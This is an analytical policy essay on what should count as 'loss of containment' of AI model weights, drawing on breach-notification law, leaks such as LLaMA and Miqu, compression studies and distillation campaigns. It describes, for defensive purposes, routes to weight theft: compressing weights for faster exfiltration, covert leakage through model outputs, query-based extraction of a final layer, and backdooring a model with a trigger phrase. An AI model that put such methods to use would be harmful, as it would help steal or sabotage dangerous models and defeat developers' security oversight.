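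A developer without logs can't tell whether exposed weights were stolen. Treating the exposure as a "loss" makes the developer responsible for that uncertainty, since it chose how much to log. A reasonable objection is that an open refinery valve that lets no oil out is only a near miss, but a refinery worker can see whether oil has spilled. The case for calling an exposure a loss is much weaker where reliable records show that nobody outside read the weights.

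### Would every unpatched flaw count?

Large computer systems always contain unfixed flaws. If a developer's stated controls include installing security updates within a week, a control-failure definition would count a single machine updated a day late as a loss of containment. A regulator that received hundreds of notices about late updates might well overlook the one about an open link to the weights.

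Requiring exposure excludes most of these events. The data protection rules make a similar distinction. The EDPB states that not all security incidents are personal data breaches, and the US memorandum separates incidents from breaches for much the same reason.

But "could have read" also needs a limit. A better test is whether an outsider had a complete path to the weights, so that no further control had to fail. Widely used software probably contains undiscovered flaws, and someone who knew about all of them might be able to read almost any file. If such flaws counted as exposure, every developer would have lost containment permanently. The Microsoft link would meet the test because the link alone was enough, while a late update on a server behind a working filter would not, because the filter would also have to fail.

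For flaws that require unusual skill to exploit, the developer could specify which attackers count. If it claims to meet RAND's level 3, an exposure would mean that a cybercrime syndicate or an insider had a complete path to the weights. A flaw that only a leading intelligence agency could exploit would not count as an exposure. But if such an agency took the weights, that should count as a loss whatever level the developer had claimed. This test is a suggestion, since neither the GDPR nor the US memorandum limits exposure in this way.

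The length of the exposure also matters, but it is better treated as a question of risk. According to the OMB memorandum, information that was on a public page for an hour is less likely to have been read than information that was there for a week. With weights, the developer can sometimes calculate the maximum amount of data that could have left. Ten minutes of exposure through a connection capped at ten megabits per second would let out at most 750 megabytes, less than 0.04% of a two-terabyte model. The calculation fails if the attacker also bypassed the cap.

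Developers should still record control failures that don't expose the weights, as refineries record near misses. Several late updates in the same month may be the first sign that a boundary is failing. The GDPR similarly requires companies to document less serious breaches that they don't have to report, and the authority can ask to see those records.

### Who draws the boundary

A developer could also avoid breaches by defining its boundary so broadly that nothing ever crosses it. If Microsoft had declared that everyone with a valid link was inside the boundary of its storage account, every visitor to the GitHub page would have been an authorised reader. A developer would probably choose a narrower boundary, such as "our staff and trusted partners", but the effect could be similar.

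Developers largely decide who may read their model weights, so under a breach-based definition they also largely decide what counts as a breach. This is a smaller problem for personal data. The GDPR protects the data wherever a company keeps it and restricts what the company may do with it, so a company can't make an unlawful disclosure lawful by adding the recipient to an access list.

The usual remedy would be to require the developer to declare its boundary in advance and have someone else audit it. The declaration should name the systems, accounts and key holders, and state what each control is supposed to prevent. Any change would need a date and a reason before it took effect, so that nobody could redraw the boundary after a problem was discovered.

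Links and tokens need their own rule in the declaration, because they can give new people access without any change to a list of accounts. In its 2023 write-up, Microsoft recommended giving SAS links access to as few files as possible and making them expire within an hour. The token on GitHub was initially valid for more than 14 months and later had an expiry date 30 years away. Under a declaration with the one-hour rule, the token would have been a control failure from the day the researchers created it, whatever was in the storage account.

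An auditor would have to do more than compare the declaration with the settings, because Microsoft's account looked private from its settings. Wiz found the link by scanning the internet for badly configured storage. An audit of weights should likewise test what an outsider can reach, and review a sample of the alerts the developer has dismissed.

The closest precedent is the contract terms the OMB memorandum prescribes. Contractors must be able to determine what federal information "was or could have been accessed and by whom", and must allow inspections and forensic analysis. These terms cover much of what an auditor would need. But a federal agency can refuse to sign a contract, and it is protecting information the public entrusted to it. A developer protecting its own weights has no such customer to demand these terms, so a regulator, or perhaps an insurer, would have to demand the audit.

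A declared boundary could also penalise careful developers. A company that lets 20 people read its weights will record a breach when a twenty-first gains access, while a company that lets in 2,000 may record nothing. The memorandum offers a partial solution by requiring contracts to state that reporting a breach is not by itself evidence of inadequate safeguards. A similar rule for weights would make it less risky for developers to declare a tight boundary.

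Even a good audit can only confirm that the boundary is where the developer says it is. A list of 2,000 readers may be accurate and still be far too long. RAND's observation that most uses of a model don't require full read access suggests a stricter standard, under which the developer has to justify each reader. Someone outside the company would then need the authority to reject a bad justification, because changing the definition's wording can't tighten a loose boundary, although it can solve the problem of unpatched flaws by requiring exposure.

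## Definitions based on unauthorised access

Under an exposure definition, a developer has lost containment if an outsider could have read the weights. A definition based on unauthorised access is stricter because it requires that someone did something with the weights without permission. The developer therefore needs evidence of what people did as well as what its controls allowed. The developer also needs a settled meaning for "access", because people use the word for at least four different things.

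### Four meanings of access

| What "access" can mean | Example |
|---|---|
| Being able to read the weights | A contractor's account can open the storage folder, but the contractor never does |
| Reading the weights | The contractor downloads the file |
| Changing the weights | The contractor replaces the file with an altered version |
| Using the model | The contractor sends questions to the model's interface and gets answers |

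Exposure means that someone is able to read the weights without permission. An access-based definition should not count exposure alone as loss of containment, since it would then be the same as an exposure-based definition.

The definition centres on reading, which in practice means that a program fetches the weights into a machine's memory or storage. A person couldn't realistically look through them all, because a two-terabyte model that stores each weight in two bytes has a trillion weights, and viewing a thousand per second would take almost 32 years. Fetching the weights already makes a temporary copy, so the important question is whether the reader can keep it.

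Reading the weights and using the model leave different records. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an insider who uses compromised credentials to enter a model registry, the store that holds a company's models, and downloads the latest weights without using the customer interface. The paper recommends watching the registry for downloads larger than routine look-ups need, and checking whether a spike in outgoing traffic follows. Someone who only used the model would appear in the interface's logs as a series of requests and answers.

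Legal definitions of access can be much wider. California's computer crime statute, which *California Online Privacy Laws* quotes, counts instructing a computer or causing output from it as access. Under that wording, anyone who sends a prompt to a model has accessed the computer that runs it. This may suit a law against computer misuse, but if a definition of loss of containment used it, every unauthorised chat would count as a loss of the weights.

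### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

A case from April 2026 shows why use of the model needs a separate name. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It let launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations use the model for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement.

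The group that gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model had apparently guessed its web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Someone working for one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, traces the group's knowledge of Anthropic's practices to information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond one vendor's environment or affected its core systems.

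None of these accounts mentions anyone taking the weights, although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes the users as "leaking" the model. The accounts describe people sending requests to a model that someone else was running. Anthropic could stop that by closing the address or revoking the contractor's credentials, even if the group reportedly still had access when the story was published. On the public evidence, this was unauthorised use of the model, not a loss of containment.

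An authority that receives a report of "unauthorised access" needs to know whether the developer can still shut the outsiders out. It can't tell if the term covers both using the model through its interface and obtaining its weights. Even without the weights, a criminal could ask a model as dangerous as this one for working exploits. That is a good reason to require developers to report unauthorised use as well, perhaps just as quickly.

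Using a model and reading its weights also involve different numbers of people. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He meant people who could use the model. Far fewer people may have been able to read its weights, and the containment boundary concerns only those people.

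### Changing the weights

Someone who changes the weights without permission has had unauthorised access to them. The change can do serious harm if, for example, an attacker trains the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase and leaves it in service. The paper on threat monitoring also warns about insiders who promote an unapproved version of a model to production. This can expose customers to a sabotaged model or replace the model's files with ones that are easier to steal.

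Changing the weights does not by itself give them to anyone, so the developer should record an unauthorised change as damage to the model's integrity, not as a loss of containment. It should then find out whether the person who made the change could also have kept a copy. Some storage systems let an account write files without reading them, but the token in Microsoft's storage link allowed both. The type of change can also help show whether the attacker read the weights. An attacker who wants to alter a model's behaviour subtly will usually need the existing weights as a starting point, whereas one who wants to destroy the file can overwrite it with random numbers without reading it.

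Ransomware is harder to classify because it has to read the weights to encrypt them, but the attackers may never send themselves a copy. Whether that counts as a loss of containment depends on when the definition treats reading as copying, a question US states have had to work out for personal data.

### Access and acquisition in US state law

US states require companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data, but the states define a breach differently. In some states an outsider must have acquired the data, while in others access is enough.

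California's Civil Code (FindLaw's version, as of January 2025) defines a breach as "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. If the data was encrypted, the company has to notify people only if it reasonably believes that the outsider also acquired the key and could use it to read the data.

New York's law also required acquisition until 2019, when the Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security (SHIELD) Act changed the wording to "access to or acquisition of". *Senate Bill S5575B* (New York State Senate, 2019) lists signs that a company may consider in deciding which has occurred. Signs of acquisition include a stolen computer, a download, or fraudulent accounts in the victims' names. Signs of access are that someone without authorisation viewed, communicated with, used or altered the information.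 The change added New York to the jurisdictions that include access in their definition of a breach, joining Connecticut, Florida, New Jersey and Puerto Rico, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *New York Becomes Fifth State to Define a Breach to Include “Access”* (2019).

States don't divide neatly into strict and lenient ones. Connecticut counts access as a breach unless encryption or a similar method has made the data unreadable, according to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart*. California has a separate provision that lets consumers sue for damages after a breach. It requires "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure", according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, so access alone isn't enough for a lawsuit either.

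New York gave little official explanation for adding access. The sponsor's memo says the law had to keep pace with technology but gives no reason specific to access. The state's attorney general had proposed an earlier version of the bill in 2017, after a breach at the credit agency Equifax affected more than 8 million New Yorkers. His office promised to close "major gaps" in the law in its announcement, *AG Schneiderman Announces SHIELD Act to Protect New Yorkers from Data Breaches* (2017), which gave viewing as an example of access.

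The law firm Nutter gave a more concrete reason why the change would matter. In a classic ransomware attack, the attacker encrypts data where it is stored without copying or viewing it. Nutter thought the old law probably did not cover such an attack and the new one probably does, though the legislature may have had other cases in mind.

ZwillGen criticised the Act for blurring the distinction it introduced, because unauthorised use is on both lists of signs. The same problem would arise with weights. A stranger's use of a developer's unreleased model is evidence that they have a copy if the model is running on the stranger's own servers, but not if they are sending requests to the developer's servers. A definition for weights should therefore list "use" as a sign only if it states where the model was running.

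The case for counting unauthorised access to model weights as loss of containment has to rest on the chance that the person kept a copy. Viewing the weights is a poor reason to count it, because nobody can learn a model by glancing at its numbers. By contrast, someone who sees a patient's diagnosis on a screen has learnt it, and the harm is done even if they save nothing.

### From reading to losing

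The argument for an access-based definition can be set out in four steps:

1. Anyone who can read the weights can copy them.
2. Copying may leave no trace.
3. A developer that can't tell whether an unauthorised reader copied its weights should assume that they did.
4. Unauthorised reading therefore counts as a loss of containment, unless the developer can exclude copying.

An attacker who can read the weights can copy them within the machine, but still has to get the copy out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has taken over a server and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker has no physical access to the server, so the weights have to leave over its network. The paper also assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. Such an attacker may be able to read the weights in minutes but need weeks to transfer them out.

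A developer shouldn't rely too much on that delay, because an attacker can compress the file first. Compressing a two-terabyte model to a quarter of its size would cut the transfer time under a ten-megabit-per-second cap from 18 days to less than five. An attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to copy the weights to a drive without using the network.

Protected hardware decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of the chip, so the person operating the machine can use the model without reading the weights. The claim doesn't apply to that person, so protected hardware isn't a counterexample to it. The hardware reduces the number of people who can read the weights, though opinions differ on how far to trust it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that existing trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of this kind, are insufficient for highly sensitive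 national security work, and proposes stronger devices to keep custody of the weights. If an attacker defeats the protection, the operator can read the weights and the claim applies again.

A definition based on unauthorised access doesn't cover the theft of a whole sealed device, along with whatever it needs to run. The thief can't extract the weights but can query the model for as long as the device works, away from the developer's filters and logs. This gives the thief most of what a stolen file would provide, but it doesn't count as a loss of containment because nobody has read the weights. The definition would need an extra rule for devices that can run the model outside the boundary.

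Whether copying leaves a trace depends on the system. A bulk download normally appears in the registry's logs and the network's traffic records, if someone keeps them and the intruder can't delete them. A more careful attacker could send the weights out slowly, disguised as the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to slow covert theft of this general kind, raising the time an attacker needs from "minutes and hours" to "days and years", which it presents as a step from RAND's level 3 towards level 4. If a developer achieved that, a brief intrusion would be much weaker evidence of a theft. In a system without such checks, an absence of traces is very little evidence that the weights weren't copied.

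The third step is a choice about who should bear the uncertainty, which technical evidence cannot settle. Some breach laws place it on the company by presuming a breach until the company shows otherwise. The strongest argument for doing the same with weights is that wrongly presuming a theft means an investigation and some embarrassment for the developer, while missing one may leave a dangerous model in unknown hands for years. However, declaring a loss after every unexplained read could produce as many notices as counting every late update would.

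The exception for cases where copying can be excluded keeps that number down if it is demanding enough. If an outsider opens a two-terabyte file and the connection drops after four megabytes, they have read 0.0002% of the model. Provided the outsider could not have altered the log, the developer can exclude a useful copy and record the event as unauthorised access without loss. The developer should also be able to exclude a useful copy if ransomware reads the entire file on a machine with no drive ports, and independent network records show that only 50 megabytes left the building that week. A statement that the developer "found no evidence of copying" should be enough only if the developer can show that copying would have left evidence.

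With that exception, the argument is reasonably sound. It supports treating unauthorised reading as a presumed loss, which is a weaker claim than equating reading with loss.

### LLaMA, Mistral and people who exceed their permission

The unauthorised readers discussed so far have mostly been intruders, but the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both began with people who had permission to access the weights. In 2023, one of Meta's approved researchers, or someone close to one, presumably passed on the LLaMA weights.

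Mistral's model surfaced in 2024 on 4chan, an anonymous message board, under the name Miqu. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in early tests by users it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, then the company's strongest open model. Some people suspected Mistral had leaked it deliberately, until its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the customer's "over-enthusiastic employee", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked version was quantised, meaning it stored its numbers less precisely to save space.

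If "unauthorised" meant only "without a valid account", the researcher who downloaded LLaMA and the customer's employee who opened Mistral's file would both have been authorised. The definition would count the leaks as loss of containment only once strangers had downloaded the posted copies without permission from either company, when it was too late to recall them. It would also not cover an employee who has put the weights on a personal drive but not yet shared them, even though this is the only stage at which recovering the drive might solve the problem.

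"Unauthorised" must therefore include exceeding a permission, as it does for personal information in the US government's memorandum on breaches. The state laws reach a similar result through a good-faith exception. In California, an employee who acquires personal information for the company's purposes does not cause a breach, provided that nobody then uses it or discloses it further without authorisation. New York kept a similar exception when it added access to its definition of a breach, as the National Law Review points out. Under a rule like this, Mistral's customer could have let its employee work with the model, but posting it would have exceeded the employee's permission.

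Criminal law shows the risk of relying on the word "access" to define loss of containment. Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* cites a federal appeals court that read the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as prohibiting unauthorised access, and California's statute as prohibiting unauthorised taking or use of information. The court acknowledged that California's own courts disagreed on the point. *California Online Privacy Laws* describes the defendant in People v. Hawkins, who left his job to start a competing business and downloaded his whole computer directory, including his employer's source code. A defendant in that position can argue that he was allowed to open the directory, but it is much harder to argue that he was allowed to take the code to a competitor.

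A definition for weights can avoid this dispute by spelling out what a permission covers. A permission for "research access" is too vague for anyone to show that it was exceeded. A better one would let a named researcher load one snapshot on the test cluster until June 30, to measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests, and would forbid copying it elsewhere. If the researcher then downloaded the snapshot to a laptop, the download would clearly be unauthorised. Mistral might have struggled to show that its leak was unauthorised, because Mensch described the leaked model as one the company had "distributed quite openly".

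Unauthorised access is not always a loss of containment. If the researcher uses the test cluster for a private project, the developer may still be able to show that no copy left the cluster. A definition should also allow for honest mistakes. New York doesn't require notice when an authorised person discloses information inadvertently and the company reasonably decides that misuse or harm is unlikely, but the company must put that decision in writing and keep it for five years. A developer whose engineer opens the wrong snapshot could keep a similar record for an auditor to check.

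Suppliers should use the same definition as the developer. When the New York bill was first introduced in May 2019, it required companies to inform their customers of unauthorised access to their data, but a company holding data for someone else still had to warn the owner only if an outsider had acquired it. If a hosting contract had the same mismatch, the host could discover an unauthorised read of the weights and have no duty to warn the developer.

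### "Unauthorised access" in developers' safety frameworks

Many developers publish frameworks that explain how they will manage severe risks from their models, including the theft of weights. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The highest overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. The reviewers found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. They also wanted one framework to explain what counts as unauthorised access.

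The passages they quote from other frameworks have the same weakness. The Emirati company G42 scored 90% for its qualitative security thresholds, the highest of the twelve. In its framework, G42 aims to make it highly unlikely that a malicious person or organisation could "obtain the model weights or access sensitive data". That sounds like an acquisition test for weights and an access test for other data, but it's unclear from the quoted text whether someone who read the weights on G42's own servers would have "obtained" them. Meta promises in its framework that, for its most dangerous category of model, access will be "strictly limited to a small number of experts". This could refer to reading the weights, using the model, or both.

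Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to specify more precisely which attackers the controls should stop, but it doesn't identify what event would show that the controls had failed. A developer could meet level 3 and still not have agreed whether an engineer's unexplained download counts as a loss of containment.

Stelling and colleagues assessed whether the commitments were present, not how good they were, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Companies also revise their frameworks, so a later version may define a term that an earlier one left open. This vagueness matters more now that California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, because it is hard to hold a company to a promise to prevent something it hasn't defined. A company could fix most of this by adding a paragraph to its framework that states separately who may read the weights, who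 may change them and who may use the model, and what the company will do when someone exceeds each permission.

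## What counts as a copy of the weights

G42 aims to stop malicious outsiders from "obtaining" its weights, which raises the question of what counts as obtaining them. Under a possession-based definition, a developer has lost containment when an unauthorised party holds a usable copy. A copy is usable if it is complete and readable enough to run a model with most of the original's capability. Opening the file and keeping nothing is therefore not a loss of containment. The definition already covers the theft of a sealed device that can run the model, so it needs no extra rule.

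### A test for a usable copy

A developer could apply the definition as a test with these conditions, all of which a copy has to meet:

- Completeness: the holder has every part needed to run the model, or can get the missing parts elsewhere.
- Readability: the holder's machines can use the numbers, because the copy is unencrypted or the holder also has the means to decrypt it.
- Retained capability: the resulting model can still do most of what the original could.

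The holder's own equipment shouldn't matter much. The largest models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory even when compressed, and few thieves have that much, but they can rent the hardware or pass the file to someone who has it. The test should therefore assume a competent holder with commercially available hardware.

"Most" is harder to define. If it means more than half, the developer has to correct for guessing. Suppose the original scores 75% on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and the copy scores 50%. The copy seems to have kept two-thirds of the original's ability, but a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing. After subtracting 25 points from both scores, the copy has kept 25 points out of 50, or half.

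Whether a damaged copy counts also depends on which abilities are tested. If a developer guards a model because it is good at exploiting software flaws, a copy that has lost most of its French but still exploits flaws is just as dangerous. The developer should name the relevant tasks before any theft and judge copies on those, because a copy could score poorly on average across general tests and still have the dangerous ability.

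### Compressed copies

The Mistral model that leaked was a quantised copy, with fewer bits for each weight. The effect of quantisation on file size is simple to calculate:

Size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits.

Published files come close to these figures. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 1.03 terabytes, about what 8-bit weights would need. Its successor, Kimi K2 Thinking, also has a trillion parameters but was only 594 gigabytes, which he attributed to 4-bit weights. In its model description, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI calls the resulting savings in memory and response time "lossless". The Hugging Face user ubergarm offers further versions of the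 model in *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, including one of about 584 gigabytes and another of about 417.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured how much performance models lose in this process. They ran more than 800 evaluations on 76 compressed versions of open models, none of them retrained after compression, and subtracted the score expected from guessing. The table combines the sizes for a trillion-parameter model with their results for Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters.

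| Bits per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters | Share of the 16-bit file | Capability kept by Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 100% | 100% (baseline) |
| 8 | 1 TB | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 25% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.375 TB | 19% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.25 TB | 12.5% | 8% |

A rule that counted a loss only when more than half of the original file had left would miss some usable copies and count some unusable ones. A complete 4-bit copy is a quarter the size of a 16-bit original, so the developer could report no loss even though the copy might be almost as capable. The first 60% of the 16-bit file would count as a loss, although those 1.2 terabytes can't run as a model. The result also depends on which file is treated as the original. If the developer archives its weights at 16 bits and serves them at 8, the same 4-bit copy is a quarter the size of the archived file and half the size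 of the served one.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) tested a one-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B. The compressed file was 3.80 gigabytes, about 7% of the size of the 54.66-gigabyte 16-bit original. On four sets of programming tasks, the compressed copy scored between 2.2 and 8.3 percentage points lower than the original. Its largest relative drop was from 26.7% to 19.2%, which is still 72% of the original's score. A threshold of 10% of the file size would therefore miss this copy but catch a 2-bit copy like the one in the table, which had lost nearly all its capability.

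A one-bit model can work when a 2-bit model fails, probably because of how each was made. The number of bits is a poor guide by itself. Zhou and colleagues found that at 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 38% of its capability with simple rounding and 91% with the best method they tried. Size also matters, since at 4 bits the smallest Qwen3 model kept 71% and the largest they tested kept 98%. If that trend continues, frontier models should tolerate compression well, but neither study tested a model anywhere near a trillion parameters.

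*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that compression usually has little effect on general benchmark scores but lowers reasoning scores more, especially at 3 bits and in smaller models. A developer that tested a recovered copy only on general knowledge might therefore overestimate how well it could plan a complicated attack.

Repeated attempts can make up for some of the damage. In the one-bit experiment, two to four attempts, with tests to pick out a working program, matched the original's score from a single attempt. Someone with a stolen copy can try as often as their hardware allows. Galanti and colleagues studied only short programming tasks, and the method needs a good way to check answers. Software attacks often provide one, since an attacker can see whether an exploit worked.

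A damaged copy can also be repaired. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found that heavily compressed small models regained much of their ability with further training, at far lower cost than training from scratch. Retained capability should therefore include what a holder could restore cheaply, and the developer should state in advance what "cheaply" means.

A developer can do most of this work before any incident. It can compress its model to several sizes, test each version, and record the size of the smallest one that still works. That figure would also help investigators judge whether a suspicious transfer was big enough to contain a working copy.

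### Encrypted copies

An encrypted disk that goes missing while its key stays safe isn't a usable copy. The weights on it are complete and the model has lost no capability, but the holder can't read them. If someone took the disk out of the containment boundary, the developer has had a breach and an exfiltration, but not a loss of containment. Several bodies of law make a similar distinction.

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it to a stated standard (15 CFR 734.18). "End-to-end" means that the data stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the intended recipient's, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. Access to the encrypted data doesn't count as a release of the technology.

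Section 734.19 covers anyone who hands over a decryption key or password knowing that this would release the technology without the required authorisation. That person needs an authorisation comparable to the one for the technology itself. The two sections therefore restrict handing over the key rather than moving the encrypted file.

The exemption does not cover data that someone intentionally stores in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, even if the data is strongly encrypted. A state-backed thief might well keep stolen weights in such a country. The regulations concern people who send data deliberately, so they are only an analogy for theft, but they are a reason to keep watching a stolen encrypted file after deciding that it isn't yet a loss.

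US health privacy rules reach a similar result by defining which data is "unsecured". Hospitals and insurers have to notify patients of breaches of unsecured health information, which excludes data that unauthorised people can't read. Under guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, encrypted data falls within this exclusion only if nobody has compromised the key, and the guidance advises keeping the key on a separate device or at a separate location. Encrypted data on a stolen laptop would count as unsecured if the decryption key was saved on the same laptop.

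The GDPR is more cautious. Article 34(3)(a) excuses a company from telling the people affected if measures such as encryption made the data unintelligible to anyone without authorised access. The theft of encrypted data is still a personal data breach, and the company must record it and assess whether to tell the authority. This is the better rule for weights, because a developer that disregards the theft of an encrypted copy will have no record to return to if the key later goes missing.

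If someone holding a stolen encrypted file later steals the key, the unmoved file then counts as a copy of the weights because the holder can run the model. The developer may notice very little. A common type of encryption key is 32 bytes long, so a limit on outgoing traffic that would delay a two-terabyte file for weeks wouldn't stop the key from getting out. Changing the key on the developer's own copies doesn't help, because the stolen copy still opens with the old key. The developer has to destroy every copy of the old key, including those in backups, before the thief gets one.

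Loss of containment for encrypted weights begins when one party, or several working together, first has both the encrypted file and the key. Suppose an intruder copies the file on March 3 and steals the key on September 20. The developer should date the breach to March 3 and the loss of containment to September 20, when the intruder first had a usable copy. If the intruder had already stolen the key in January, the loss would date from March 3.

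If the developer finds out in November that the intruder had the key in September, the loss still dates from September, and the November date matters for any reporting deadline. Similarly, the EDPB's guidelines on personal data breach notification warn that a company may have to notify after all if someone compromises the key or finds a weakness in the encryption software. For weights, a sensible precaution would be to keep the case open as long as any copy of the key exists.

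### Single layers, adapters and early snapshots

An outsider can sometimes get part of the weights without accessing the weight file. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that queries to a commercial model's interface could reveal its final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for possible next words. They recovered this layer, in a mathematically equivalent form, from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the layer's width in GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

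OpenAI had approved the extraction in advance, and the researchers deleted what they recovered. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

One layer is not a usable copy because it can't produce an answer without the rest of the model. In a trillion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and 7,000 numbers for each token, the final layer would hold 1.12 billion parameters, or about 0.1% of the total. But if someone extracted that layer without permission, weights would have left through an interface that should return only answers. The developer should record that as a breach and, as OpenAI and Google did, fix the interface.

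An intruder could also take a whole model as ten partial copies in ten separate incidents, none of which meets the completeness condition on its own. The developer should therefore assess the combined total of everything that the same party may hold.

Completeness can't depend only on the size of the piece, as adapters show. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that adjusts an existing model for a particular purpose, and it is often less than 1% of the model's size. An adapter alone is useless if the underlying model is secret, but it is all a thief needs if anyone can download that model. If the "incomplete models" in Fireworks' bulletin were adapters, they could have been complete in every way that mattered to the customers who made them.

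An early snapshot is a complete copy of an unfinished model. One from the first week of training may produce little but nonsense, but one from halfway through may be better than anything the developer has released, even if it is much weaker than the final model. Comparing the halfway snapshot only with the final model would understate the danger of its theft, because a model with less than half of the final model's ability could still be extremely capable.

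A simple solution is to treat every snapshot that the developer has reason to protect as a separate original. A stolen copy then keeps all the capability of its original. This also covers snapshots taken before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Such a snapshot may do worse than the finished model as a polite assistant, but its holder doesn't need to remove any refusals.

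### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. An outsider can also distil a competitor's model without access to its weights. The resulting model has different weights, and possibly a different architecture, but it may still do many of the same things.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They had allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions,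 violating the American companies' terms of use. The agencies also assessed that the Chinese government probably knew.

The warning is one government's accusation, and some of its details are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August, so GPT-5's answers can't have shaped the original R1, though they may have gone into a later version. The discrepancy doesn't refute the general claim, but it shows how hard it is to trace a finished model back to particular answers.

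Sources also disagree about how well distilled copies perform. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that such campaigns produce models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, citing research from 2023 and 2024, states that distilled models typically do much worse than the model they learned from. Both could be right if the newer campaigns are larger or better designed, or if distilled models do well on popular tests but less well elsewhere. The gap between distilled models and their originals may also narrow, since Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) describes a reported flaw at OpenAI that could have made distillation cheaper.

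People who want the definition to include distillation can argue that a distilled model, like a stolen copy, runs beyond the original developer's control. Kratsios added that distillation can remove guardrails. If containment is meant to keep a dangerous ability away from people who might misuse it, a definition that ignores distillation leaves open a route that the agencies believe companies are already using on a huge scale.

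Under the usable-copy test, a compressed copy counts even though almost every number in it differs from the original, because it can still do the same work. If capability is the reason a compressed copy counts, it seems arbitrary to exclude a distilled model that can do the same work.

Whether a model counts as a copy of the weights depends on how it was made. A compressed copy counts because someone had to read the original weights to make it, and the containment boundary exists to control who can read them. A distilled model does not count because it is made from answers that the developer sold to customers or that outsiders obtained through the interface, and those answers are supposed to leave the boundary. If they counted as escaping weights, every developer with a public service would be constantly losing containment.

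Distillation also has no clear moment of loss. A stolen file becomes usable on a particular day, even if investigators have trouble finding out which. In distillation, no single answer among millions transfers the model, and any number of tokens chosen as the threshold for loss would be arbitrary. The developer usually can't inspect the other company's training data to see what it used.

Permission is also a problem. The three agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, and their complaint concerns unauthorised access and restricted capabilities. Whether a distillation campaign was allowed may depend on the terms of use, so a developer could create or erase a "loss" by changing those terms, even though what the outsider learned stayed the same.

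Distillation and weight theft also call for different remedies. Against distillation, the agencies recommend looking for unusual accounts, subtly altering answers to suspected distillers and sharing intelligence between companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some warning signs, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limit. These measures can weaken a distillation campaign in progress, but they have no effect on a weight file that a thief already has.

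On balance, distillation should stay outside the definition of loss of containment. Developers could report it separately as "capability extraction", and a campaign that reproduced a dangerous ability might deserve as urgent a report as a theft. A separate name would help because current terms blur the difference between distillation and theft. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) gives "model extraction" as another name for distillation attacks, and Help Net Security lists "exfiltration" among the tactics in the agencies' warning. An official who read only those words could easily conclude that someone had taken the weights.

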